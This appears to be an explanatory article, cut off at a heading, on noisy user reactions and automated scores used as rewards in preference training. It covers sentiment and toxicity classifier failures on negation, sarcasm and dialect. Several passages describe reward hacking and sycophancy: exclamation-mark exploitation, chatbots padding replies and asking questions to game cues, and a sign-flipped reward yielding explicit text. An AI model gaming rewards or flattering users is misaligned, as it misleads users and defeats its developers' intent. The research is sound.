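# Robustness of user reactions and automated judgements as rewards in preference training

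## How reactions and automated ratings become training rewards

Preference training adjusts a language model towards the responses that people prefer, after the model has been trained to predict text and follow instructions. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps: train a language model to follow users' questions, fit a reward model to human preference data, and optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

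Preference training uses a numerical reward as a stand-in for what people think of an answer. In early systems, this reward came from paid annotators who compared answers. A company that runs a chat service has cheaper sources, such as hearts, thumbs and the wording of a user's next message, and software can rate answers without any user involved. Any of these sources can misrepresent what people think, and no one checks for such errors later in the pipeline.

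### From a response to a trained policy

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a waterproof jacket under 80 euros.

1. The assistant responds with a jacket that costs 95 euros.
2. The user reacts: "Thanks anyway, I'll keep looking."
3. A program turns the reaction into a label. If it counts thanks as approval, the label is 1; if it recognises that the search failed, the label is 0.
4. The developer trains a reward model on many responses labelled in this way. The reward model takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, its prediction of how well people would receive that response.
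5. The policy, which is the language model in training, writes fresh responses to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

The reward signal is the number used to train the policy in the last step. The reward model produces this number by scoring responses that no user has seen, extrapolating from users' reactions to other responses.

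*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gave this sequence its standard form. About 40 hired contractors filled the role that the user has in the jacket example. The paper also describes the sequence as a loop in which developers can collect new comparisons on the current best policy, train a new reward model on them and then train a new policy.

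Developers also simplify this sequence. They can use an existing classifier as the reward, such as a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral, or a toxicity classifier, which scores how rude, hateful or abusive a text is. They can also get the labels from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare responses. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced the human comparison labels for harmlessness with a language model's choices and left the rest of the pipeline unchanged. A simpler method is to use the reward as a filter, keeping the responses that pass and fine-tuning the model to imitate them.

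### What a reward model learns from a label

A heart or a thumb attaches to one response, with no second response beside it. The usual loss for such one-sided labels, meaning the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,s)\sim D}\big[\,s\log p_\phi(x,y) + (1-s)\log(1-p_\phi(x,y))\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt together with any earlier conversation, $y$ is the response, and $s$ is the label, 1 for approved and 0 otherwise. $D$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\phi$ is the reward model's adjustable weights. $p_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's predicted probability that the label is 1. If the model predicts 0.9, the loss on that example is about 0.1 when the label is 1 and about 2.3 when it is 0. The loss gives every label the same weight, whether or not the label is correct.

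The loss is lowest when $p_\phi$ equals the share of similar responses that got the label 1. So a reward model trained on hearts learns to predict how often people click a heart, which is related to quality but not the same. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, train a reward model of this kind at Meta. They label a response 0 whenever it gets no heart, so the labels don't distinguish a user who disliked the response from one who simply read on.

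Annotators more often compare. They see two responses to one prompt and mark one as better, which makes a preference pair. The standard way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden score and that the chance of winning a comparison depends on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,y_w)}}{e^{r_\phi(x,y_w)} + e^{r_\phi(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

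$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that one response to a prompt is preferred to another as $P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma(r_\phi(y_w) - r_\phi(y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other one, $\succ$ means "wins against", $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each response an even chance, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scored response an 88% chance. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero and can't show on their own whether a response is good, only how it compares with another. InstructGPT's developers chose a zero by shifting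 the scores so that their labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

Preference data usually starts out with more information than which of two responses is better. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Other projects ask for a rating from 1 to 5, or for the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale. As Lambert describes, common practice then reduces all of this to a winner and a loser, so the difference between "slightly better" and "far better" is mostly lost before training.

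### Optimising the policy

With a reward model in hand, the developer looks for the policy that earns a high reward without moving far from where it began:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ has weights $\theta$ and answers prompt $x$ with response $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. $D$ is now a set of prompts. The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the policy differs from the reference model. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses, which is 0 when the models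 agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely give. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. They also restate a known result about where this optimisation ends up if it runs to completion:

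$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

$\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small difference in reward can have a large effect when $\beta$ is small. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one has a reward 0.2 higher, the optimal policy produces that response about 1.5 times as often as the other at $\beta = 0.5$, and about 7.4 times as often at $\beta = 0.1$.

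Two popular methods use the labels without training a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, solves the formula above for the reward and substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry loss, where $Z(x)$ cancels. Minimising this loss trains the policy directly to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, needs only a "desirable" or "undesirable" label on a single response. It raises or lowers that response's probability relative to the reference model, measured against a baseline that estimates the policy's general drift. KTO therefore suits thumbs and hearts, which don't come in pairs. Neither method has a separate reward model that a developer could inspect or correct before the labels affect the policy.

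### What each signal can observe

Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a thumb, a heart or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is approval or disapproval inferred from what the user says or does next. The distinction comes from research on search engines. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) emphasises purpose and awareness. People who give explicit feedback know that the system will treat it as a judgement, whereas people who give implicit feedback are getting on with their own task and may not know that anyone is collecting it. Han and colleagues call a heart click implicit, but it is explicit by the definition given here because the user presses on the message and picks the heart on purpose.

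Implicit feedback is appealing because it is plentiful. Users rarely rate responses, as Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, so they use mouse movements and gaze instead. Cruder behavioural signals include whether the user came back the next day, whether the user replied at all, and how long the reply was. The last two appear in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023).

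Most work on chat infers the user's reaction from their next message. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) sorts these messages into praise and four negative reactions, a scheme that *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) adopts. In the negative reactions, the user rephrases the request, says that the response was wrong, says that it was wrong and explains how to fix it, or asks for something that was missing. A correction identifies the fault, while a rephrased request only suggests that there was one. An older scheme that the 2024 paper draws on also includes cases where the user ignores the error and carries on, which looks much like satisfaction in a chat log.

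Automated ratings come from a classifier, reward model or LLM judge rather than from the user. Developers can use these tools to score the user's reaction, to find out whether the user was pleased, or the model's response, to find out whether it is polite, safe or good. Errors in scoring the reaction misrepresent what the user thought, while errors in scoring the response penalise or favour a way of writing regardless of what the user thought.

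| Signal | What it observes | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit feedback | That a user chose to rate, and in which direction | The reason; the view of everyone who did not rate |
| Implicit feedback | The user's words or behaviour after the response | Whether those words or actions were about the response at all |
| Sentiment or toxicity classifier | The wording of one text | Who wrote it, to whom, and whether the task succeeded |
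| Reward model | The conversation and the response | This user's reaction; it predicts from other people's |
| LLM judge | Whatever the developer puts into its prompt | Anything outside the prompt, such as the state of a booking system |

Kongsilp (2026) points out in *Learning through Discernment* that a user's reaction carries no information that the user did not have. This limits every signal that starts from the user, and a better classifier can't remove the limit. Someone who can't tell that the medical advice was wrong, or that the refund never went through, will rate the response by how it looked. Rewarding responses for how they look is one way to produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

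### False accepts, false rejects and the pattern behind them

A false accept is a failed or disliked response that the signal counts as approved. A false reject is a good or liked response that the signal counts as disapproved, or misses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on programs that verify a model's answers, defines the matching rates. Write $r^*$ for the reward that the designer intends and $\tilde r$ for the reward that the signal gives, each either 0 or 1:

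$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$$

The false-accept rate $\rho^+$ is the share of bad responses that pass, and the false-reject rate $\rho^-$ is the share of good responses that fail. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that when checking mathematics, LLM judges tend to accept wrong solutions, while rule-based checkers reject correct ones written in an unexpected form.

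Training data can contain many failed responses even when the false-accept rate is low, because the mix also depends on how often the model fails and how many good responses the signal misses. Suppose an assistant fails on 700 of 1,000 requests and the signal wrongly accepts 5% of those failures, or 35 responses. If the signal also misses 80% of the 300 successes, as a rarely used button might, it accepts only 60 of them. Failures then make up 37% of the 95 accepted responses.

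The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. *Checking the Checkers* calls an error random when, for responses of the same true quality, it is independent of the prompt and the response, and systematic when it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A user accidentally tapping the wrong rating button is a random error, which a policy can't learn to cause. A classifier that gives extra credit for exclamation marks makes a systematic error, and a policy can learn to produce exclamation marks in response. This is an example of reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

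User reactions can be biased as well as noisy. Millions of people share the habit of politeness, so its effect doesn't average out as random mistakes do. If an apologetic tone draws more thanks after a failure, the policy can learn to apologize. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) understates this bias by repeating a common summary, that human feedback has much noise and little bias while AI feedback has little noise and much bias. The summary is right about AI feedback, since a single judge applies the same quirk to every response.

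### Where words and verdict part

Sarcasm is a standard example of a user reaction that a classifier can misread. *Automatic Sarcasm Detection* (2016) defines it as a positive surface sentiment with an implied negative one, as in "Great, another wrong answer." *A Survey on Automated Sarcasm Detection on Twitter* (2022) adds less common variants, including a neutral surface with a negative meaning. The word "wrong" makes the first example easy to recognize, but "Great, just what I needed" can be recognized as sarcasm only from the failed response before it. A classifier that misses the sarcasm produces a false accept, because it counts the user's complaint as approval.

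Sarcasm can also use a complaint to express pleasure, though *A Survey on Automated Sarcasm Detection on Twitter* notes that some researchers classify this as humblebragging instead. Taking such a complaint literally produces a false reject.

Negation can cause errors even without irony. A program that counts only the feeling words classifies "not bad at all" as a complaint and "not at all good" as approval. To do better, it has to find the negating word, work out which words it applies to, and work out how it changes their sentiment. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes the traditional shortcuts for the last step, which flip the sign of a word's sentiment score or move the score by a fixed amount, and reports that neither captures the real effect. The effect varies too much from word to word. In *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017), "good"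 and "better" have similar positive scores, but "never good" is clearly negative (−0.542) and "never better" is strongly positive (0.666).

Classifiers can also misread language used by a particular group, even when its meaning is plain to its speakers, because of what the classifiers have learned. African American Language (AAL) is the rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, and researchers usually compare it with White Mainstream English (WME), the variety that American schools and media treat as standard. In AAL, an uninflected "be" marks a habit, so "it be getting my questions right" means that the assistant regularly gets them right. A classifier trained mostly on WME may treat the verb as a mistake and miss that this is a broader compliment than "it got my question right". Vocabulary can cause similar errors. A gay user who writes "finally, some advice for us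 queers" is pleased and is using a word that was long an insult as an ordinary name for the group, but a toxicity classifier that responds to the word alone scores the message as abuse. If the assistant writes in either way, its own response can be wrongly given a low score, and training then discourages the policy from writing that way.

In a polite give-up, a user warmly thanks the assistant for its effort after a failure, then leaves. Kongsilp gives the example "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own". Like sarcasm, this message combines warm words with a negative verdict, but a sarcasm detector would miss it because the thanks are sincere. The second sentence implies the verdict, since the user will now do the job alone. A classifier therefore has to identify what the thanks are for before it measures how warm they are. Even that fails when the user wrongly believes that the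 task succeeded, because the thanks are then for the result, and only a check of the result itself would expose the error.

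## Sentiment classifiers as rewards, under negation and sarcasm

Two 2019 studies used sentiment as a reward. One scored the model's text and the other scored the user's reply. Both produced models that behaved in ways their developers hadn't planned.

### Happier fiction and a reversed sign

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive mood. The model received 32 to 64 tokens of a passage (a token is a word or part of one) and generated 24 more.

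They built two rewards for this task. The first used a classifier they had trained on Amazon product reviews. The reward was the log odds that the text was positive, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the classifier's probability of "positive". The log odds are 0 at $p = 0.5$ and rise without limit as $p$ approaches 1, so the policy can always increase its reward by raising $p$ further. The second was a reward model fitted to 5,000 choices by hired labellers, who picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations.

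Labellers then compared the two policies on 1,024 passages and preferred the one trained on human choices in 77% of them. This is probably because the classifier had learned how satisfied customers write, which is a poor guide to a cheerful scene in a novel. The 77% probably overstates the gap, since the judges came from the same labelling service as the people whose choices had trained that policy. People also found it hard to judge consistently. When two of the researchers picked the best of four continuations, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

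The results in both cases depended heavily on the KL penalty. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it from the run with the review classifier, the policy stopped writing English and produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

Another run failed because of a coding bug. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy earned most for the continuations that the reward model scored lowest. A reversed reward usually leads to gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The combined effect was to push sentiment down while still holding the policy close to natural language:

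$$\text{intended:}\;\; r_\phi - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \qquad\qquad \text{in effect:}\;\; -r_\phi - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

The researchers had told labellers to rate sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. Because this text got the lowest scores, the policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the passage. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller halt a run, just as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

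The bug reversed the reward for every response, so its effect was obvious. A classifier that mishandles negation or sarcasm reverses the reward only for the messages it misclassifies. A model trained on such a reward could seem normal in most conversations, so a developer might not notice the problem without testing for it.

### Learning from the mood of a reply

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put more than 40 chatbots online over several months and collected 14,232 pairs of user input and bot response. They then trained new chatbots on this fixed dataset, computing the rewards mostly from the users' replies.

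For sentiment they used DeepMoji, a model trained on tweets to predict which emojis appear in them. Given a user's reply $u$, DeepMoji puts out a probability $p_k(u)$ for each of 64 common emojis. The researchers chose a weight $w_k$ for each emoji, higher for happier ones, and took the weighted sum as the reward:

$$r_{\text{sentiment}}(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{64} w_k\, p_k(u)$$

A bot therefore earned more when the user's reply resembled tweets with smiling emojis. Six other cues went into the total reward:

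- whether the user's mood improved over the conversation
- how long the conversation lasted
- how many words the user typed
- how often the user typed "ha"
- how close the bot's response was in meaning to the user's message
- whether the bot asked a question

The weights were nearly equal. Sentiment counted for 14% of the total, and the improvement in mood for another 14%.

The training method was Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much reward will follow each possible next word. A network that learns from a fixed record can't test phrases on users, so it tends to overrate phrases that the record hardly covers. To counter this, Jaques and colleagues added a KL penalty, as in RLHF, for diverging from the initial chatbot. Their setting was equivalent to $\beta = 2$.

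Without the penalty, the bots exploited the cues that depended on their own output. They asked a question every turn and used all 30 tokens they were allowed, in sentences such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the bots stayed fluent but became more polite, cheerful and supportive. Jaques and colleagues confirmed this change in tone by counting phrases such as "no worries" and "you'll be okay". When one user opened with "hey, what's up?", the bot replied that it was "so happy that you're not alone", and the user thanked it for being nice. The researchers presume that this style had drawn positive replies in the recorded conversations.

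It is less clear whether the bots got better. Crowd workers rated them on five seven-point scales. Among bots trained on one cue each, the sentiment bot had the highest total, 15.4 out of 35. The bot trained on users' upvotes and downvotes scored 13.0, which the researchers attribute to the small number of votes. The margins of error on the two totals overlap. The researchers report in a footnote that the new bots drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than the pre-trained chatbot did, but their quality ratings were no higher.

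So a sentiment reward can change how a model talks without making people think the conversation is better. This can happen even if DeepMoji reads users correctly, since they may have sincerely enjoyed the kindness. How often sentiment models misread people is a separate question, which researchers have mostly studied outside training.

### Negation

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced a testing method called CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy*. To test negation, they wrote templates such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and filled each slot from a list to generate every combination, including "I didn't love the food" and "I can't say I like the service". The template determines the correct label, so the failure rate is the share of sentences that a model gets wrong. Google's commercial sentiment model failed on 76.4% of the sentences from this template.

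They ran harder tests on three commercial models and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had fine-tuned on movie reviews. The failure rates below are percentages.

| Example | Correct label | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | positive or neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
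| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | negative | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |

People talk to assistants in much the same way. "I thought you'd get this wrong, but you didn't" has the form of the second example, and a model that misreads this compliment produces a false reject. "I wouldn't say, after three attempts, that this is great" has the form of the third, and misreading it can produce a false accept. In both sentences the negating word is far from the sentiment word, so a rule that checks only neighbouring words misses the connection.

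These failures had not shown up in ordinary accuracy figures. RoBERTa was right on 94.8% of the movie-review test set, and on 93.9% of the test sentences that contained negation. Microsoft's own team also had benchmarks for negation, but in a five-hour session with CheckList it found bugs it hadn't known about. One of the team's tests used sentences like "I wish it was good", which express negation without a negating word.

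The table shows which constructions cause a model to fail, but it is little evidence of how often a model would misread real users, because Ribeiro and colleagues published a selection of tests with high failure rates and the sentences are all artificial. The models also date from 2019. RoBERTa's lead over the commercial models suggests that much of the problem was already fixable then, although RoBERTa still failed on more than half of the questions answered with "no".

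### Scores that move with a name

Sentiment scores can also depend on words that express no feeling. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018) examined 219 entries to a competition on detecting emotion in tweets. Kiritchenko and Mohammad generated 8,640 sentences from 11 templates to compare sentences that differed only in the person mentioned. For example, "The conversation with Amanda was heartbreaking" should get the same score as the same sentence about Ebony.

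Of the 36 entries that predicted overall sentiment, 29 gave consistently more positive scores to sentences with names common among European Americans, 4 did so for names common among African Americans, and 3 showed no significant difference. For gender, 22 entries gave more positive scores to sentences about women and 9 to sentences about men. Most of the differences were small, averaging 0.03 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest was 0.34.

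Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave open whether a gap of 0.03 matters in practice. In preference training, that depends on $\beta$. Suppose a developer used such a score directly as the reward, and two versions of a sentence were equally likely under the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would produce the favoured version $e^{0.03/0.1} \approx 1.35$ times as often as the other. With a gap of 0.34, it would produce it about 30 times as often.

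BERT showed a cruder version of this bias in the CheckList tests. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the models neutral self-descriptions such as "I am a black woman", and BERT always labelled them negative when the identity word was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian". The commercial models labelled them neutral. Both studies vary who a sentence is about, rather than testing how a classifier treats the language that a group uses.

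### Sarcasm as the writer meant it

Testing a classifier on sarcasm requires texts whose true label is known. For a long time, researchers took the label from a hashtag such as #sarcasm or from annotators who read the text. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) showed that these two sources can disagree badly. In one well-known dataset, annotators had judged 58% of the tweets with a sarcasm hashtag to be non-sarcastic. Neither source is reliable, because people also use the hashtags to talk about sarcasm, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!", and annotators can only guess what the writer meant.

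Oprea and Magdy had writers label their own tweets. Each participant supplied one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets, explained why the first was sarcastic, and rewrote it without sarcasm. One tweet thanked an author for "being so entertaining" at a book signing. Its writer explained that the author had accused them, in front of a large audience, of lying about having a flight to catch. A reader who wasn't there would have little reason to doubt that the thanks were sincere.

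Culture is another reason that writers and readers disagree. When trained linguists in India relabelled tweets that Americans had labelled, they disagreed with the Americans more than annotators of the same nationality disagreed with each other. Oprea and Magdy therefore chose annotators who matched in country and gender, and took the majority view of three. These readers still recovered the writers' labels with an F1 score of only 0.616.

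F1 combines two rates. Precision $P$ is the share of texts flagged as sarcastic that really are, and recall $R$ is the share of sarcastic texts that get flagged:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A classifier used as a reward should aim to predict the writer's own label, because its purpose is to find out what the user thought. A developer who pays annotators to label reactions gets the readers' interpretation instead. A classifier trained on those labels learns the annotators' mistakes, and a test set labelled by the same annotators won't reveal them. The sarcasm detectors that Oprea and Magdy tested had scored up to 0.874 on older datasets, but the best of them scored 0.364 on the writers' own labels.

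Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues (2022), in *SemEval-2022 Task 6*, turned this approach into a competition called iSarcasmEval. The English test set had 1,400 texts, 200 of which their writers had meant as sarcastic. Labelling every text sarcastic would give an F1 of 0.25 (precision 1/7, recall 1). The organisers' BERT baseline scored 0.348, and the best of 43 teams reached 0.605 with an ensemble of three large classifiers. If that ensemble's precision and recall were about equal, it missed roughly 40% of the sarcastic texts, and roughly 40% of the texts it labelled sarcastic were not.

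Missing sarcasm is linked to misjudging sentiment. Abu Farha and colleagues point to a 2014 competition in which sentiment classifiers did significantly worse on sarcastic tweets than on others. A classifier that misses the sarcasm can still get the sentiment right, however, since a sarcastic text can contain an openly negative word.

### Current language models

Most of these classifiers are small by today's standards, and a large language model that can read a whole conversation should do better. The recent evidence is patchy, and much of it concerns models that newer ones have replaced.

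Gole and Miranskyy (2025), in *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, tested models on political comments from Reddit, where writers often mark their own sarcasm with "/s". GPT-4, with no training on the task, had an accuracy of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.75. Half of the comments were sarcastic, so labelling every comment sarcastic would already give an F1 of 0.67, and the gap between 0.75 and the 0.605 from iSarcasmEval therefore overstates the difference in performance. Llama-2-13b, a much smaller model, reached 0.83 on both measures after fine-tuning, about as good as the average person. A developer who wants to catch sarcasm may therefore gain more from fine-tuning a small model on writers' labels than from prompting a large one.

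Prompting has given mixed results. *Commander-GPT* (2025) reports that elaborate step-by-step reasoning prompts did little to improve sarcasm detection in models that take both images and text. In *Sarc7* (2025), the task was to sort sarcastic lines into seven types, including polite and deadpan. The best result, from Gemini 2.5 with a prompt built around emotions, was an F1 of only 0.37 averaged over the types. Naming the type is harder than noticing the sarcasm, so this score doesn't mean that Gemini 2.5 would miss most sarcastic replies.

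Sarcasm is hard to detect in typed replies partly because they have no tone of voice. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) measured an F1 of 73.3 out of 100 on English clips when the system had the words, the sound and the video, and 64.6 without the sound. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, describes a benchmark on which models trained on English from countries such as Britain and Australia did worse on English from countries such as India, especially on sarcasm. The survey also concludes that making models larger doesn't guarantee that they understand sarcasm, particularly when it depends on culture or context. Even a 32-billion-parameter model used to label real reactions has misread sarcastic ones.

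The 2026 results on negation come from question answering and logical inference, so they apply to sentiment only indirectly. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that open-weight models often answer negated questions wrongly even though parts of the network process the negation correctly. Attention modules in the late layers then favour a simple shortcut, and accuracy rose greatly when the researchers disabled those modules. They studied Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in detail, small models of the kind a developer might run cheaply over millions of messages.

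In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), language models' accuracy changed dramatically depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix, as in "unlikely", or as the word "not". The paper also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026), in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation and 100% of the time when it contained a compound one. These results give developers a reason to avoid negated instructions when they prompt a model to label reactions.

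These results are evidence that small open-weight models still mishandle some negation and that models of several sizes still miss sarcasm that depends on context. They don't include an error rate for the strongest models of 2026, which may well handle most of the CheckList sentences. The book-signing tweet would remain hard for any model, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to classify it.

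### One reply through three scorers

Suppose a user asks for a cake recipe and says they are allergic to nuts. The assistant suggests a walnut cake, apologises, and then suggests another walnut cake. The user replies, "Great, another recipe with walnuts. Not bad at all."

A simple word-level scorer might give "great" +3 and "bad" −3, and count any total above 0 as approval. A user reaction that contains each word once then totals 0, so the reply earns no reward. If the user disapproved, this label is correct, but only because the two scores happen to cancel.

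If a new rule flips the sign of a feeling word after "not", "not bad" becomes +3, the total rises to +6, and the reply counts as strong approval. The rule correctly scores "not bad at all" as literal praise, but the praise is sarcastic, so better handling of negation has produced a false accept.

A contextual reader, such as a language model that sees the whole conversation, has more evidence to use. The user asked for no nuts, the response included them, and the word "another" indicates that the mistake was repeated. Sincere praise would make no sense here, so the reader should label the reply as disapproval. If the user had asked for more walnut recipes, the same words would be sincere.

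| Scorer | User is allergic to nuts | User asked for more walnut recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0, no approval (correct) | 0, no approval (false reject) |
| Word list with negation rule | +6, approval (false accept) | +6, approval (correct) |
| Contextual reader, if it reasons correctly | disapproval (correct) | approval (correct) |

Neither word list can get both columns right, because it receives the same input in both cases. A language model given only the reply has the same problem, however capable it is. So the developer's choice of input can matter as much as the choice of scorer.

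### From a misread reply to a trained model

Jaques and colleagues rewarded bots for the sentiment of real replies, some of which may have been sarcastic, so a sarcasm error could have reached their trained dialogue models. They chose DeepMoji partly because it had done well on sarcasm benchmarks after further training, but they report no test of how their emoji score handled sarcastic replies. The sarcasm benchmarks test only classifiers, not dialogue models trained on their output. Together, these studies show that classifiers misread sarcasm and that a sentiment reward changes how a model talks, but none traces a sarcasm error into a trained model, so that link is an inference.

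A fairly simple, direct test would have users mark their own sarcastic replies, as the participants in Oprea and Magdy's study did with their tweets. A developer would then train two policies from the same starting model, one on the raw sentiment scores and one with the marked replies' scores corrected, and compare how often each repeats the responses that had drawn sarcasm.

The two policies would probably differ most if users were sarcastic only about one kind of failure, such as a mistake that the assistant has already apologised for, because the raw scores would then reward that mistake.

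## Toxicity classifiers and the language of minority groups

A toxicity classifier that scores a dialect as rude can mistake satisfied users for angry ones and train the policy to avoid the dialect.

Much of the research on this bias concerns Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It scores the toxicity of a short text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to make people leave the discussion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. Researchers used it to filter training text in 29 of these papers and to evaluate language models in 61. Jigsaw is closing the service at the end of 2026, so the results below are largely historical, but they are an unusually well-documented case of a biased score that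 affected trained models.

Hartmann and colleagues point out that the score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic. A text that scores 0.7 isn't necessarily ruder than one that scores 0.5. If a developer rewards low scores, the policy learns to write text that the classifier confidently labels as civil. A dialect that lowers this confidence then reduces the reward, even if the score never gets high enough for a moderator to remove the text.

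### How a word comes to predict toxicity

A toxicity classifier learns from texts that people have labelled. For Perspective, according to Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Jigsaw and Google had panels of ten people rate each of millions of online comments. The classifier learns which words go with which ratings. For a single word $w$, Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

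$$\frac{P(\text{toxic}\mid w)}{P(\text{not toxic}\mid w)} = \frac{P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{not toxic})}\times\frac{P(w\mid \text{toxic})}{P(w\mid \text{not toxic})}$$

Suppose 10% of the comments are toxic, and the word "gay" appears in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of the others. The word multiplies the odds of toxicity by 6, from 1:9 to 6:9, so a comment containing it has a 40% probability of being toxic, up from 10%. A neural network also uses the surrounding words, but a short sentence has few of them. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

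Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, attribute the high rate of toxicity labels on text by or about minorities to sampling bias and annotation bias. Sampling bias arises because people direct a lot of abuse at minorities, so the names of these groups appear often in toxic comments, even if every label is right. Annotation bias arises because crowdworkers who don't know African American Language (AAL) often misjudge it as toxic. Adding harmless examples can correct sampling bias, but it won't correct annotation bias if the same workers label the new examples.

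Annotators' beliefs also affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a study described in the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAL as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The study also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to these annotators' ratings.

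### False positives on African American Language

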